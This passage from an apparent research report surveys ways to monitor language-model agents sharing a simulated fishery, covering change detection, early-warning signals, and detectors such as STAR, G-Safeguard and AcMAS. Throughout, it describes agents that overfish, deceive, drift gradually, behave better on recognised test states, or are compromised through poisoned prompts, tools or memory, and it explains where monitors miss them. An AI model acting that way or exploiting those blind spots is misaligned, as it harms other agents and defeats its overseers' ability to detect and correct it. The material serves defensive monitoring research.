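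The simulations also have to match the current environment. If regrowth has slowed and the simulator still doubles the fish stock, the estimated debits will be wrong for every agent. The monitor should therefore run the regrowth test before the simulations.

### Judging a partner by results

An agent often cannot see its partner's actions, or lacks the compute to simulate their consequences. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposes a simpler algorithm for these cases. The agent judges its partner only by the rewards the agent itself receives.

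Again the designer trains a cooperative and a selfish policy. The agent then simulates many games between two cooperators and many between a cooperator and a defector. At each point in the game, it sets a threshold between the totals a cooperator earns in the two cases, close to the low end of the totals from games between two cooperators. The agent cooperates while its own total is above the threshold and defects while it is below.

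Suppose that after 100 turns, a cooperator scores below 150 points in the worst tenth of cooperative games and averages 80 points against a defector. With 95% of the weight on the first figure and 5% on the second, the threshold is 146.5 points. Bad luck can still push the score below the threshold when the partner is honest. Lowering the threshold reduces these false alarms but leaves more defectors undetected.

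Peysakhovich and Lerer tried this in a fishing game they designed. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Young fish appear on one side and are worth 1 point each, or 3 once they have matured and swum to the other side. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner. The algorithm cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

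The algorithm failed when losses were rare and large. In an altered version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Partners earned 3.3 points more by cooperating with the algorithm than by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer then replaced the fixed loss with a 10% chance of losing 20 points, which is the same on average. With this change, partners earned 5.7 points more by defecting over 1,000 time steps. A defector could score several times before the algorithm lost anything. amTFT still rewarded cooperation, because it estimated the expected harm of each action instead of waiting to see whether the harm occurred.

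When the environment changes, the more important error is mistaking a cooperating partner for a defector. If a shared stock regrows more slowly, both agents catch less, and their total catches can fall below a threshold calculated for the old conditions. Each agent then starts to defect, and cooperation ends although neither had broken the agreement.

Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the agents' rewards with each other to handle hidden changes that affect both equally. If a poor season cuts both catches from 10 tons to 7, their ratio is still 1. If one agent takes 14 tons and leaves the other with 7, the ratio is 2. This is the same comparison between agents as before, and it requires each agent to know what the other received.

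They also prove that the algorithm makes cooperating more profitable than defecting in the long run. The proof assumes that the long-run average reward does not depend on the starting state. The lake in GovSim violates this assumption because once its stock has collapsed, it stays empty whatever the agents do.

Both algorithms date from a time when researchers trained small neural networks from scratch for a single two-player game. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later proposed a graph-based tit-for-tat for dilemmas in which the players' positions differ. For language-model agents, the two algorithms are more useful as designs for a monitor than as evidence of how well one would work.

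### Detecting when something changed

The regrowth factor will vary a little from round to round, so the monitor needs a rule for deciding when a low reading means a lasting change. The standard choice is CUSUM (cumulative sum). *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, traces it to a 1954 proposal by Page.

CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets it fall below zero. Suppose the measured factor normally averages 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the monitor is looking for a drop to 1.8. For normally distributed measurements, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio then works out as 20 × (1.9 − reading), and the monitor adds this number to the total after each round. Here it raises an alarm when the total reaches 5, and regrowth slows in round 5:

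| Round | Measured factor | Amount added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.10 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.85 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.05 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.80 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.85 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 1.75 | +3 | 6 (alarm) |

The next normal reading cancels the low one in round 3, and unlike in the earlier betting test, a long normal period doesn't delay detection.

Because CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, operators judge it by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that CUSUM achieves the best possible trade-off between the average time to a false alarm and the worst-case delay. This holds when the distributions before and after the change are known. In the example, a false alarm comes about once in 700 rounds, and a drop to 1.8 takes about three rounds to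 detect.

Three rounds is a long time to wait with this lake, because fixed quotas of 10 tons reduce the stock from 100 to 40 tons before the third low reading arrives. If each agent takes a tenth of the stock instead, 73 tons remain at that point. A policy that responds to the stock therefore gives the monitor more time to find out why the stock is falling.

The operator can run one CUSUM on regrowth and one on each agent's catch relative to the agreed policy. The order of the alarms is only weak evidence of the cause, because a large change in regrowth may trigger an alarm sooner than a small defection that began earlier.

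### Slow drift in agents that learn

Like the earlier tests, CUSUM is slow to detect small changes. If the regrowth factor in the example fell only to 1.95, the same rule would take about 70 rounds on average to detect it. Retuning the rule can shorten this delay only so much. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a mean that shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. Even a CUSUM designed for exactly that shift would need more than a thousand observations on average to detect it if its threshold were 7.

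A learning agent can change in many steps of this size. No single round then marks the start of the defection, and the early steps add almost nothing to the total.

A monitor that adjusts to changed circumstances can miss a slow drift in an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent's catch rises by 0.1 tons a round, and the monitor compares each catch with the agent's average over the previous ten rounds. The difference is always 0.55 tons. If the alarm threshold is 1 ton, the monitor will raise no alarm, even though after 50 rounds the agent takes 15 tons instead of 10. The monitor should therefore update its estimate of the environment but keep the agreed policy fixed until someone decides to change it.

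Comparing the agents may not help either, because agents that learn from each other can drift together, much as contributions declined across the o1-mini groups in the public-goods game. The regrowth test would then show nothing wrong.

An operator of software agents can save a set of states from a period of good cooperation and regularly present them to a copy of each agent. If the copy takes 12 tons of fish from a lake where the agent used to take 9, the agent has changed. If it still takes 9, the cause is more likely to be a change in the environment. The copy needs the agent's current memory, because stored information can change a language-model agent's behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same. The test fails if the agent recognises the saved states and behaves better in them than it does in normal operation. The operator can also ask the agent why it changed course, but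 that has its own difficulties.

### When behaviour and environment drive each other

There may be no single answer to whether the agent or the environment changed, because each can affect the other. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) models a resource whose condition affects the incentive to overuse it. In the model, strategies that earn more become more common, and the mix of strategies improves or degrades the resource.

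*Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) describes a cycle that can result when defecting is the better strategy in a rich environment and cooperating is better in a poor one. Defectors take over while the resource is plentiful and deplete it. Cooperators then recover and restore it, after which defectors spread again.

The agents' behaviour and the state of the environment affect each other in this cycle, so an operator might wrongly blame the environment alone after seeing only the low point, or the agents alone after seeing only the spread of defection. Defection in this model starts to spread when the stock looks healthiest, so a monitor that checks individual catches only after the stock has dropped would miss the start. Panic buying, by contrast, increases as the stock falls, so the operator should measure how each agent behaves at both high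 and low stock levels.

Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, show that the joint behaviour of strategies and the environment also depends partly on their relative speeds of change. Software agents can revise their strategies within minutes, while a resource may take much longer to recover. An operator therefore can't assume that a cycle will correct itself before the resource is gone.

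A change in incentives does not excuse an agent for deviating from the agreed policy, but it does affect the remedy. Replacing the agent will achieve little if its successor has the same reason to defect when the lake is full. A stronger penalty at high stock levels would address the cause.

### Warning signs in the system as a whole

Some researchers look for signs that a whole system is close to collapse, without examining individual agents. The idea comes from ecology and climate science, where gradual change can push a system past a tipping point, so that it shifts abruptly to a different state. Near some kinds of tipping point, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. The effects of these disturbances then accumulate, so the system's state varies more and each measurement is more similar to the last.

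A simple model shows how these signs are connected. If a disturbance in the stock halves each round, it takes just over three rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size, and the variance of the stock is 1.3 times that of the random shocks. If the disturbance shrinks by only a tenth each round, the same recovery takes 22 rounds and the variance is 5.3 times that of the shocks.

In *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (2016), Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues tested whether similar signs precede a collapse of cooperation. They simulated a network of 100 agents that play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In each step, a random agent leaves and a newcomer joins. The newcomer copies the strategy and some of the connections of an existing agent, and successful agents are more likely to be copied. Cavaliere and colleagues gradually raised the share of connections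 that newcomers copy, which made the network denser and, past a certain point, easy for cheaters to take over.

At each setting, they placed a single cheater in a network of cooperators and waited until it died out or took over, 20,000 times in all. They tracked four indicators: how quickly the network got rid of the cheater, the largest number of cheaters at any time, the average number of links per agent, and the ratio of cooperator-cooperator links to cooperator-cheater links. They did not test rising variance.

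As the risk of collapse grew, cheaters took longer to disappear and became more numerous before they did. The average number of links showed the most consistent trend. But when payoffs only weakly influenced whom newcomers copied, the link average was an accurate warning sign only close to the collapse, while the other three measures were moderately accurate earlier.

The experiment relied on knowing which agents were cheaters, and Cavaliere and colleagues concede that finding them in a real community would be daunting. Their indicators also came from repeated tests, but an operator usually has only one running system. To avoid risking cooperation in the live system, an operator of software agents could copy the whole group into a simulation, plant a defector there, and measure how long cooperation takes to recover. Repeating this every month would show whether the group was becoming more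 fragile.

### False alarms and missed collapses

Signals taken passively from a single system are much less reliable. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured the error rates of such signals on three records: a simulated population under growing pressure, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, and simulated 500 new records from each model. They then compared how well the two groups could be told apart by a trend in the variance and by a likelihood test of which model fits a record better.

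| Record | Collapses detected by variance, at 5% false alarms | Collapses detected by the likelihood test, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, at 90% detection | False alarms from the likelihood test, at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, variance did about as well as chance. Even the best figure in its column would make a poor alarm. If one monitoring period in twenty precedes a collapse, and a signal detects 25% of collapses with a 5% false alarm rate, only about one in five of its alarms will be correct. The table also overstates how well both methods work, since the simulated systems behaved exactly as the theory of tipping points assumes.

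Some collapses give no such warning. Boettiger and Hastings list collapses caused by a large outside shock, a chance fluctuation, or a change too rapid to leave a trend. A defector that suddenly empties the lake would count as a large outside shock. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that the usual signals can be absent even in fairly simple ecological models. Conversely, Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no tipping point.

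Past collapses are also a misleading test of these signals. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations in an unchanging environment and picked out 266 that had died out by chance. These were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and stronger correlation between successive measurements, because an unlucky run of losses produces both. Operators who validate a signal only on groups that collapsed will overestimate how well it works. Operators should also record how often the signal appears in groups that continued to cooperate.

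The signals need more data than a fast collapse provides. The three records had 40, 16 and 121 measurements. A full GovSim run has only 12 rounds, and one greedy agent can empty the lake in three rounds.

A monitor cannot identify a defecting agent from the stock level, or even from a correct warning. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends treating such warnings as a source of hypotheses to investigate. In the fishery, a warning could justify lowering everyone's catch for a few rounds while the monitor measures regrowth and compares the agents' records, but it would not justify penalising any one agent.

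## Detecting uncooperative language-model agents from messages and internal signals

A monitor can detect overfishing from catches and stock levels only after the fish are gone, which is too late if one agent empties the lake in a single round. To stop such an agent, the monitor needs information from before the catch, which it can get from the messages agents exchange while they plan the next round and from the numbers a language model computes while it decides.

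Researchers have built four main kinds of detector from this material:

| Method | Input | Training data | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Text of the messages | None, only instructions | A verdict on each sentence or message | Misses selfish plans that contain no false statement |
| Message graph | Messages, and who sent them to whom | Past conversations, with or without labels | An anomaly score for each agent | Misses defectors that write like everyone else |
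| Output uncertainty | Probabilities of the options the agent is choosing between | Finished runs, labelled as successes or failures | The probability that the run will succeed | Misses agents that are certain they want to defect |
| Internal activations | Numbers computed inside the model | Records of normal behaviour | Distance from normal behaviour | Flags unfamiliar but harmless behaviour |

### A language model that reads the conversation

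The simplest detection method is to have a second language model read the agents' messages. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, built such a judge, called STAR. It splits each message into sentences, judges whether each one is factually correct, and rates its confidence in that verdict from 0 to 1. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for the sentences it judges false, so two such sentences with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 1.5. If the score passes a threshold, STAR adds corrections to the agent's message and excludes the agent from the group's final vote.

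Luo and colleagues tested STAR on groups that discuss multiple-choice questions while some members push a wrong answer. They tested 18 combinations of three question sets, three models, and saboteurs working either alone or together. On average, STAR raised the share of questions the group answered correctly by 37 percentage points. This figure measures the group's accuracy, so it doesn't show how many saboteurs the judge identified.

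A judge that only checks whether messages are true is poorly suited to detecting uncooperative agents in a fishery. "I need 25 tons this month" is selfish but not false, and threats and early claims to a large share would pass for the same reason. The judge might catch a panicking agent that misstates how many fish are left, but it can't check a promise of restraint until the agent has acted.

An operator can give the judge a different question without retraining it, such as whether a message is compatible with the agreed policy. The judge could then detect a threat from a single message, but deception would remain hard to detect because a deceptive agent writes what an honest one would.

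Adding up the confidences also penalises agents that write a lot. Suppose the judge wrongly marks one honest sentence in 20 as false, with a confidence of 0.8. An honest agent that writes five sentences a round then has an average score of 0.2, while one that writes 50 averages 2. Dividing the score by the number of sentences would fix this, but would let an agent hide one harmful claim in a long message.

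### Messages as a graph

A graph-based detector compares messages with each other instead of checking their claims. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It represents the agents as a graph, with links from senders to receivers. A neural network combines each agent's embedding with those of its neighbours and calculates an anomaly score. The operator can cut off agents with suspicious scores.

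Researchers often compare detectors of uncooperative agents with two existing ones, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. G-Safeguard learns from conversations in which the malicious agents are labelled, while BlindGuard learns without labels and so doesn't require examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect.

In tests by Luo and colleagues, groups protected by G-Safeguard answered more questions correctly than groups protected by STAR in three of the 18 combinations, all of which used LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning questions. With GPT-5-Nano agents and saboteurs that worked together, groups answered 52% of questions correctly under G-Safeguard and 41% under STAR. One possible reason is that STAR's judge checks facts, and an inference can be faulty without containing a false factual statement.

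The graph method relies on harmful agents writing differently from the rest. In the fishery, a deceptive agent that promises to take 10 tons has much the same embedding as an honest agent that makes the same promise. The method can also flag the wrong agent. If four agents persuade each other to take larger catches and the fifth objects, the fifth is the outlier, and cutting it off removes the only agent still arguing for the agreement. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) found in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that embeddings also separate agents less well as the group repeats the same content over several rounds.

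Another problem is that these detectors assume all agents speak in synchronised rounds (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *When Agents Go Rogue*). In many working systems, each agent acts whenever a task reaches it, and some messages arrive late, so the graph no longer resembles the ones the detector learned from. This would matter less in GovSim, which runs in rounds, than in a group of agents that share out office work.

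### Uncertainty in the agent's output

A language model chooses each piece of text from a probability distribution, and the shape of that distribution shows how settled the choice is. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) uses this to predict failures. Its monitor reads the distribution at the points where an agent writes something important to its decision. In GovSim, these points are every mention of an amount of fish, both in the agent's reasoning and in its final choice.

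The monitor calculates up to three statistics at each of these points. The first, entropy, is high when several options have similar probabilities. For example, entropy is about 0.1 for an agent that gives 10 tons a probability of 98% and 12 tons 2%, and 1.1 for an agent evenly split between 8, 10 and 12 tons. The other two, varentropy and kurtosis, describe how uneven the distribution is.

The monitor takes the highest value of each statistic in a turn. A simple classifier combines some or all of these values with the turn number to estimate the probability that the run will succeed. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

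Barbi and colleagues trained the classifier on finished runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark individual mistakes. They used separate runs to choose the statistics and threshold that worked best. The method doesn't need full access to the model. For GPT-4o, which is available only through OpenAI's service, they used the ten most probable tokens at each position.

The monitor was tested in a deduction game called WhoDunitEnv. In one version, two agents try to identify a culprit among ten suspects. One agent knows what the culprit looks like, the other knows what every suspect looks like, and the first accusation ends the game. In the other version, all agents can see 20 suspects, each agent has a few clues about the culprit, and any agent can make the accusation. When the monitor intervenes, the game restarts.

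| Model | Gain in the version with two roles | Gain in the version with equal roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.3 points | 4.5 points |

These gains are in the percentage of games in which the agents found the culprit. With two roles, allowing a second reset raised the average gain from 9.0 to 11.8 points, but with equal roles it brought no further improvement. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Llama 3.1 70B with 14 suspects and two resets. The classifier in that test was trained on games with ten suspects, so it also worked at a difficulty outside its training data. With two roles, allowing one reset made games 1.6 times as long on average, and allowing two made them 1.9 times as long.

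Part of the gain could come from giving the agents another attempt. To check this, Barbi and colleagues also triggered resets with the classifier that did worst on the validation runs. Qwen 2.5 72B solved 59.8% of games without resets, 62.0% with the worst classifier and 70.1% with the best one. Most of the benefit therefore depended on resetting at the right moment. Resetting only the agent that triggered the alarm led to 56.6% of games being solved, slightly fewer than without resets, perhaps because the misleading messages were still in the conversation.

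In GovSim, Barbi and colleagues reset the agents to their last discussion and had them repeat it with no memory of the first attempt. The reset could not put fish back in the lake. They allowed one reset per run. With Qwen 1.5 110B, the number of runs that lasted all 12 rounds rose from 7 to 11 out of 20 (35% to 55%), which could easily be due to chance. The average run lasted 1.2 rounds longer.

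GPT-4o groups kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing in every run, with or without resets. Their efficiency (total catch as a share of what the lake could sustainably provide) rose from 69% without resets to 76% with them. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so this improvement is also uncertain.

The method needs examples of both success and failure. Barbi and colleagues left Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B out of the GovSim tests because groups of agents using these models almost never succeeded. An operator whose agents almost never fail would have too few examples of failure, and might have to cause some deliberately in a simulation.

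### Confusion is different from self-interest

Most of the agents that Barbi and colleagues call "rogue" were confused. The researchers reviewed 50 alarms raised by Llama 3.1 70B in the version with two roles. In 48%, an agent had shared incorrect information. In 16%, it kept asking about the same suspect after getting the answer, in 8% it had lost track of its role, and in 4% it had forgotten something it had been told. They found no visible problem in the remaining 24%, some of which may have been false alarms.

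A self-interested agent may be confident in its choice. Entropy depends on how the probabilities are spread, not on which option receives them, so an agent that puts 98% on taking 25 tons has the same entropy as one that puts 98% on taking 10. The other two statistics are also the same if the remaining probabilities match, and the classifier doesn't receive the amount. An honest agent that splits its probability between 9 and 10 tons would therefore look more suspicious than a defector that puts nearly all of its probability on 25.

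To tell confident defectors from confident cooperators, the classifier needs the size of the planned catch and the agreed policy. Training on runs with confident defectors wouldn't be enough. The classifier could learn that certainty predicts collapse, but it would then flag confident cooperators too.

The reset is also designed to correct mistakes. A second discussion can correct a false belief about the fish stock, but it doesn't change what an agent gains by overfishing. A defector trying to get more than its share can use the discussion to negotiate again.

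### Activations inside the model

While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Xu and colleagues built a detector, AcMAS, on the idea that these numbers can reveal a disturbance in an agent's reasoning even when its messages look normal. It works in four steps:

1. The operator records agents during normal work. For each response, AcMAS takes the activations of the model's last layer at the final token, the last piece of text the agent writes.
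2. It scales each list to the same length and averages them into a prototype of normal behaviour.
3. For each new response, it measures the cosine distance from the prototype. The distance is close to 0 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, and grows as they diverge.
4. It flags the agent if the distance exceeds 0.12.

About 50 normal records were enough for stable results, and the detection steps added only 0.22% to the model's response time. Agents that run on different models need separate prototypes.

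Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on agents compromised by misleading material in their prompts, tools or memory. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged agents that are compromised) and recall (the share of compromised agents that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1. In each cell below, the first figure is for agents that act in synchronised rounds and the second is for agents that act independently.

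| Task and source of the misleading material | AcMAS | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions, prompts | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.35 |
| Maths problems, prompts | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.33 |
| Tool use, tool outputs | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.31 |
| Retrieval from a database, memory | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.33 |
| Multi-step questions, memory | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.32 |

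AcMAS scored higher on every task, and its scores barely changed when the agents acted independently instead of in rounds. In the paper's abstract, the best rival's average for independently acting agents is 0.38, but G-Safeguard's scores in the detailed results average 0.43. AcMAS's advantage is therefore about 0.50 instead of the stated 0.55. G-Safeguard's results also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.3. The developers of AcMAS made this comparison, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

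Even with these scores, an operator would get many false alarms. On the maths problems, AcMAS flagged 5% of normal cases. If it checks five honest agents in each of 12 rounds and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%.

Precision also depends on the proportion of agents that are compromised. On the maths problems, AcMAS detected 95% of compromised cases and flagged 5% of normal ones, with a precision of 95%. These figures are consistent only if about half of the cases were compromised, but Xu and colleagues report compromising at most 40% of the agents in these tests. With the same error rates, precision would be 83% if one agent in five was compromised and 16% if one in a hundred was.

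AcMAS can also correct an agent it flags. It moves the agent's activations towards the prototype and has the model write the response again. The correction is stronger when the activations are further from the prototype. On the multi-step questions, groups with AcMAS produced a final answer, right or wrong, in 96% of tasks, compared with 68% when G-Safeguard removed suspected agents.

AcMAS requires access to a model's activations. Xu and colleagues used models with published weights, including GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3 8B. Operators who rent a closed model through an online service normally don't have this access, so they can't use AcMAS unless the provider runs it. In a group that mixes open and closed models, AcMAS would cover only some of the agents.

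A change in circumstances can also make a normal agent look compromised. Xu and colleagues found that detection gets worse when agents move to a new kind of task, and recovers once the operator adds 50 to 100 normal records from that task. In a fishery, the first sharp fall in the stock might move all five agents away from the prototype at once. Comparing the agents with one another helps here, as it did with catches.

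Gradual change is harder to handle. When agents act in rounds, AcMAS updates its prototype after each round, giving 70% of the weight to the old prototype and 30% to the latest activations of agents it hasn't flagged. On the multi-step questions, this raised the F1 score from 0.87 to 0.95. But if the whole group drifts slowly towards overfishing, the prototype drifts with it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested a defence against an attacker that shifts activations gradually.

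### From compromised agents to self-interested ones

The compromised agents that Xu and colleagues tested had received different information from the others, but a self-interested agent may run on the same model as its cooperative neighbours and read the same messages. If AcMAS responds to traces of foreign text in an agent's input, it will miss a self-interested agent like this, though it may detect one if it responds to an intention to harm the group. High F1 scores on compromised agents don't show which of the two AcMAS responds to.

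Kulshreshtha and colleagues planted uncooperative agents that followed written plans. A detector could catch such agents by recognising the plan's text in their activations, and still miss an agent that decides to overfish by itself.

Agents that overfish without instructions make a better test. Llama 3.3 70B is a good candidate because its weights are public and its groups' fish stocks usually collapsed even without a planted defector. An operator could record activations in such runs and check whether those before large catches differ from those before small ones. Some large catches will be miscalculations rather than deliberate defections. A detector that finds both can still protect the fish stock, but the operator needs to know which kind it found before choosing a remedy.

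Agents can fail to cooperate even when no attacker is present. A prototype of normal behaviour built from the o1-mini groups in the public-goods game, for example, would include free-riding. The operator should therefore build the prototype from records in which the agents followed the agreed policy.

Barbi and colleagues trained their classifier to predict whether the run succeeded, which is a useful label whatever causes a collapse, but gave it only a few measures of uncertainty as input. AcMAS uses much richer internal signals but compares them only with normal behaviour. An operator could combine these strengths by training a classifier on activations to predict whether an agent's next catch will exceed the agreed policy. This seems more promising for self-interested agents than either method alone, but neither paper tests it.

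The more performance a detector loses on self-interested agents, the longer it takes to support a reliable alarm. The betting test described earlier can combine the detector's flags over several rounds. The next table shows the average time to an alarm, ignoring overshoot, if the detector flags an honest agent in 5% of rounds and the threshold is again 100. The detection rates are hypothetical, but the first is close to the rate AcMAS achieved on compromised agents.

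| Rounds in which the detector flags the defector | Multiplier for a flag | Multiplier for no flag | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 0.05 | 1.7 rounds |
| 40% | 8 | 0.63 | 8 rounds |
| 15% | 3 | 0.89 | 66 rounds |

In the first row, the alarm takes at least two rounds in practice, because one flag multiplies the monitor's money by only 19. That is barely fast enough for a lake that can fail in the third round. A detector that flags defectors only 15% of the time would be far too slow, even though it flags them three times as often as it flags honest agents.

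The calculation also assumes that an honest agent has the same 5% chance of being flagged in every round, whatever happened before. Detectors that compare agents with a norm can easily violate this assumption, because whatever makes an honest agent unusual often persists. If an honest agent is flagged every round because its role or writing style is different, a monitor using the bet in the first row would raise a false alarm after two rounds. The operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate separately for each agent, in the role it will have.

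## Requiring agents to explain their actions

The right response to a high catch or a detector's flag depends on why the agent acted as it did, which neither signal shows. The operator can ask the agent for a rationale, its stated reason for the action. A defector can lie, so the operator also needs a way to check the answer.

### One catch, four explanations

Suppose five agents have agreed to take 8% of the stock each. Together they would take 40 tons from a full lake, 10 tons less than the lake can replace. Their policy has two exceptions. An agent may give unused quota to another, and an agent may match someone else's overcatch once, in the following round. In round 5, agent A takes 12 tons instead of 8. In round 6, agent B takes 12 tons and agent E takes only 4.

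B's catch could have any of four causes:

| Cause | What happened | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A faulty gauge gave B a stock of 150 tons, and 8% of that is 12 | The reading in B's log | Repair the gauge |
| Changed circumstances | E handed half its quota to B | A message from E before the catch | None needed |
| Justified retaliation | B matched A's overcatch | A's catch in round 5, and B's return to 8 tons in round 7 | Deal with A |
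| Defection | B wanted more fish | The other explanations fail | Deal with B |

The published catches are consistent with all four causes, because A overfished and E left 4 tons of its quota uncaught. The size of the fish stock doesn't narrow down the cause either, since the group took its usual 40 tons in round 6.

A defector will probably offer one of the three innocent explanations. Asking is still worthwhile, because each explanation commits B to a claim that the monitor can check, about a gauge reading, a message or an earlier catch rather than B's own motives.

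### Justified and unjustified defection

The other agents also need to know B's reason. If agent C doesn't realise that B was retaliating, C treats B's catch as an ordinary overcatch and matches it in round 7. Agent D may then match C in round 8. A's single overcatch can spread through the group in this way, even though every agent after A believes it is following the policy.

Researchers study this problem in models of indirect reciprocity, where agents cooperate to earn a good reputation with third parties. In each round, one player (the donor) can sacrifice some of its payoff to give another player (the recipient) a larger benefit. The others then judge the donor as good or bad, which affects who will help it later.

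The simplest rule, called image scoring, rates a donor as good if it helps and bad if it refuses, so a donor that refuses to help a known defector damages its own reputation. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) notes that players may therefore stop punishing defectors, which could make cooperation unstable.

A better rule also takes the recipient's reputation into account. Refusing a good recipient is unjustified defection, while refusing a bad one can be justified. Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined the rules that use the donor's action and both players' reputations, and found eight that maintain cooperation and resist defectors. These are known as the leading eight. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, summarise what the eight have in common:

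- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Any donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad donor becomes good again by helping a good recipient.

The norms differ in how they judge a good donor that helps a bad recipient, and in what happens when both players are bad. The last column of the next table comes from simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, in which each norm competed with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Each player kept its own record of reputations, saw 90% of the encounters between others, and misread 5% of the actions it saw.

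| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Average share of players using the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0% |
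| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50%, but without any cooperation |

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that all players agree on everyone's reputation. When players keep separate records, one mistake can lead to further disagreement. If a donor wrongly believes that a recipient is bad and refuses to help, observers who know the recipient is good will consider the refusal unjustified and mark the donor as bad. Observers who share the donor's mistake will consider it justified, so the observers will now disagree about the donor as well.

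The disagreements do more damage than the misreadings. If a population follows consistent standing and shares one record with a 5% error rate, the equations of Glynatsi and colleagues imply cooperation in about 95% of encounters. When agents kept separate records, Hilbe and colleagues found that cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate exceeded 5%, even when everyone saw every encounter.

L3 to L6 failed for a different reason. Under these norms, a bad donor becomes good by refusing a bad recipient, so defectors can regain good standing by refusing to help each other. In a population with equal numbers of norm followers, cooperators and defectors, the followers rated between 31% and 50% of the defectors as good. The fishery's matching rule has the same weakness if any agent can use it. The operator should therefore reserve it for agents in good standing and state that no agent may match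 a justified match.

Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms which fail under private information might sustain full cooperation if players shared and discussed what they saw. Their model doesn't include communication, so it doesn't test this, but they cite an experiment in which gossip changed people's beliefs and aligned their behaviour even though everyone had watched the same interaction.

Another remedy is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with a graded score, so that one misreading matters less. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) studied this approach in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, four of the norms recovered from disagreements more often and more quickly with graded scores, but scores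 that were too fine-grained worked less well.

Knowing why an agent acted may not settle every dispute about the action. Glynatsi and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people regard "justified" punishment as justified, and agents trained on human writing might be just as divided.

### When talk carries information

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed how much a listener can learn from such messages. In their model, a sender knows a value that the listener doesn't, and the listener chooses an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range that contains the true value. On their assumptions, talk is more informative when the sender and listener have more similar preferences.

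An example shows how quickly the information disappears. Suppose an agent needs between 0 and 10 extra tons of fish this month, with every amount equally likely, and only the agent knows how much. The operator wants to grant exactly the amount needed, while the agent wants 1 ton more. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wants granted.

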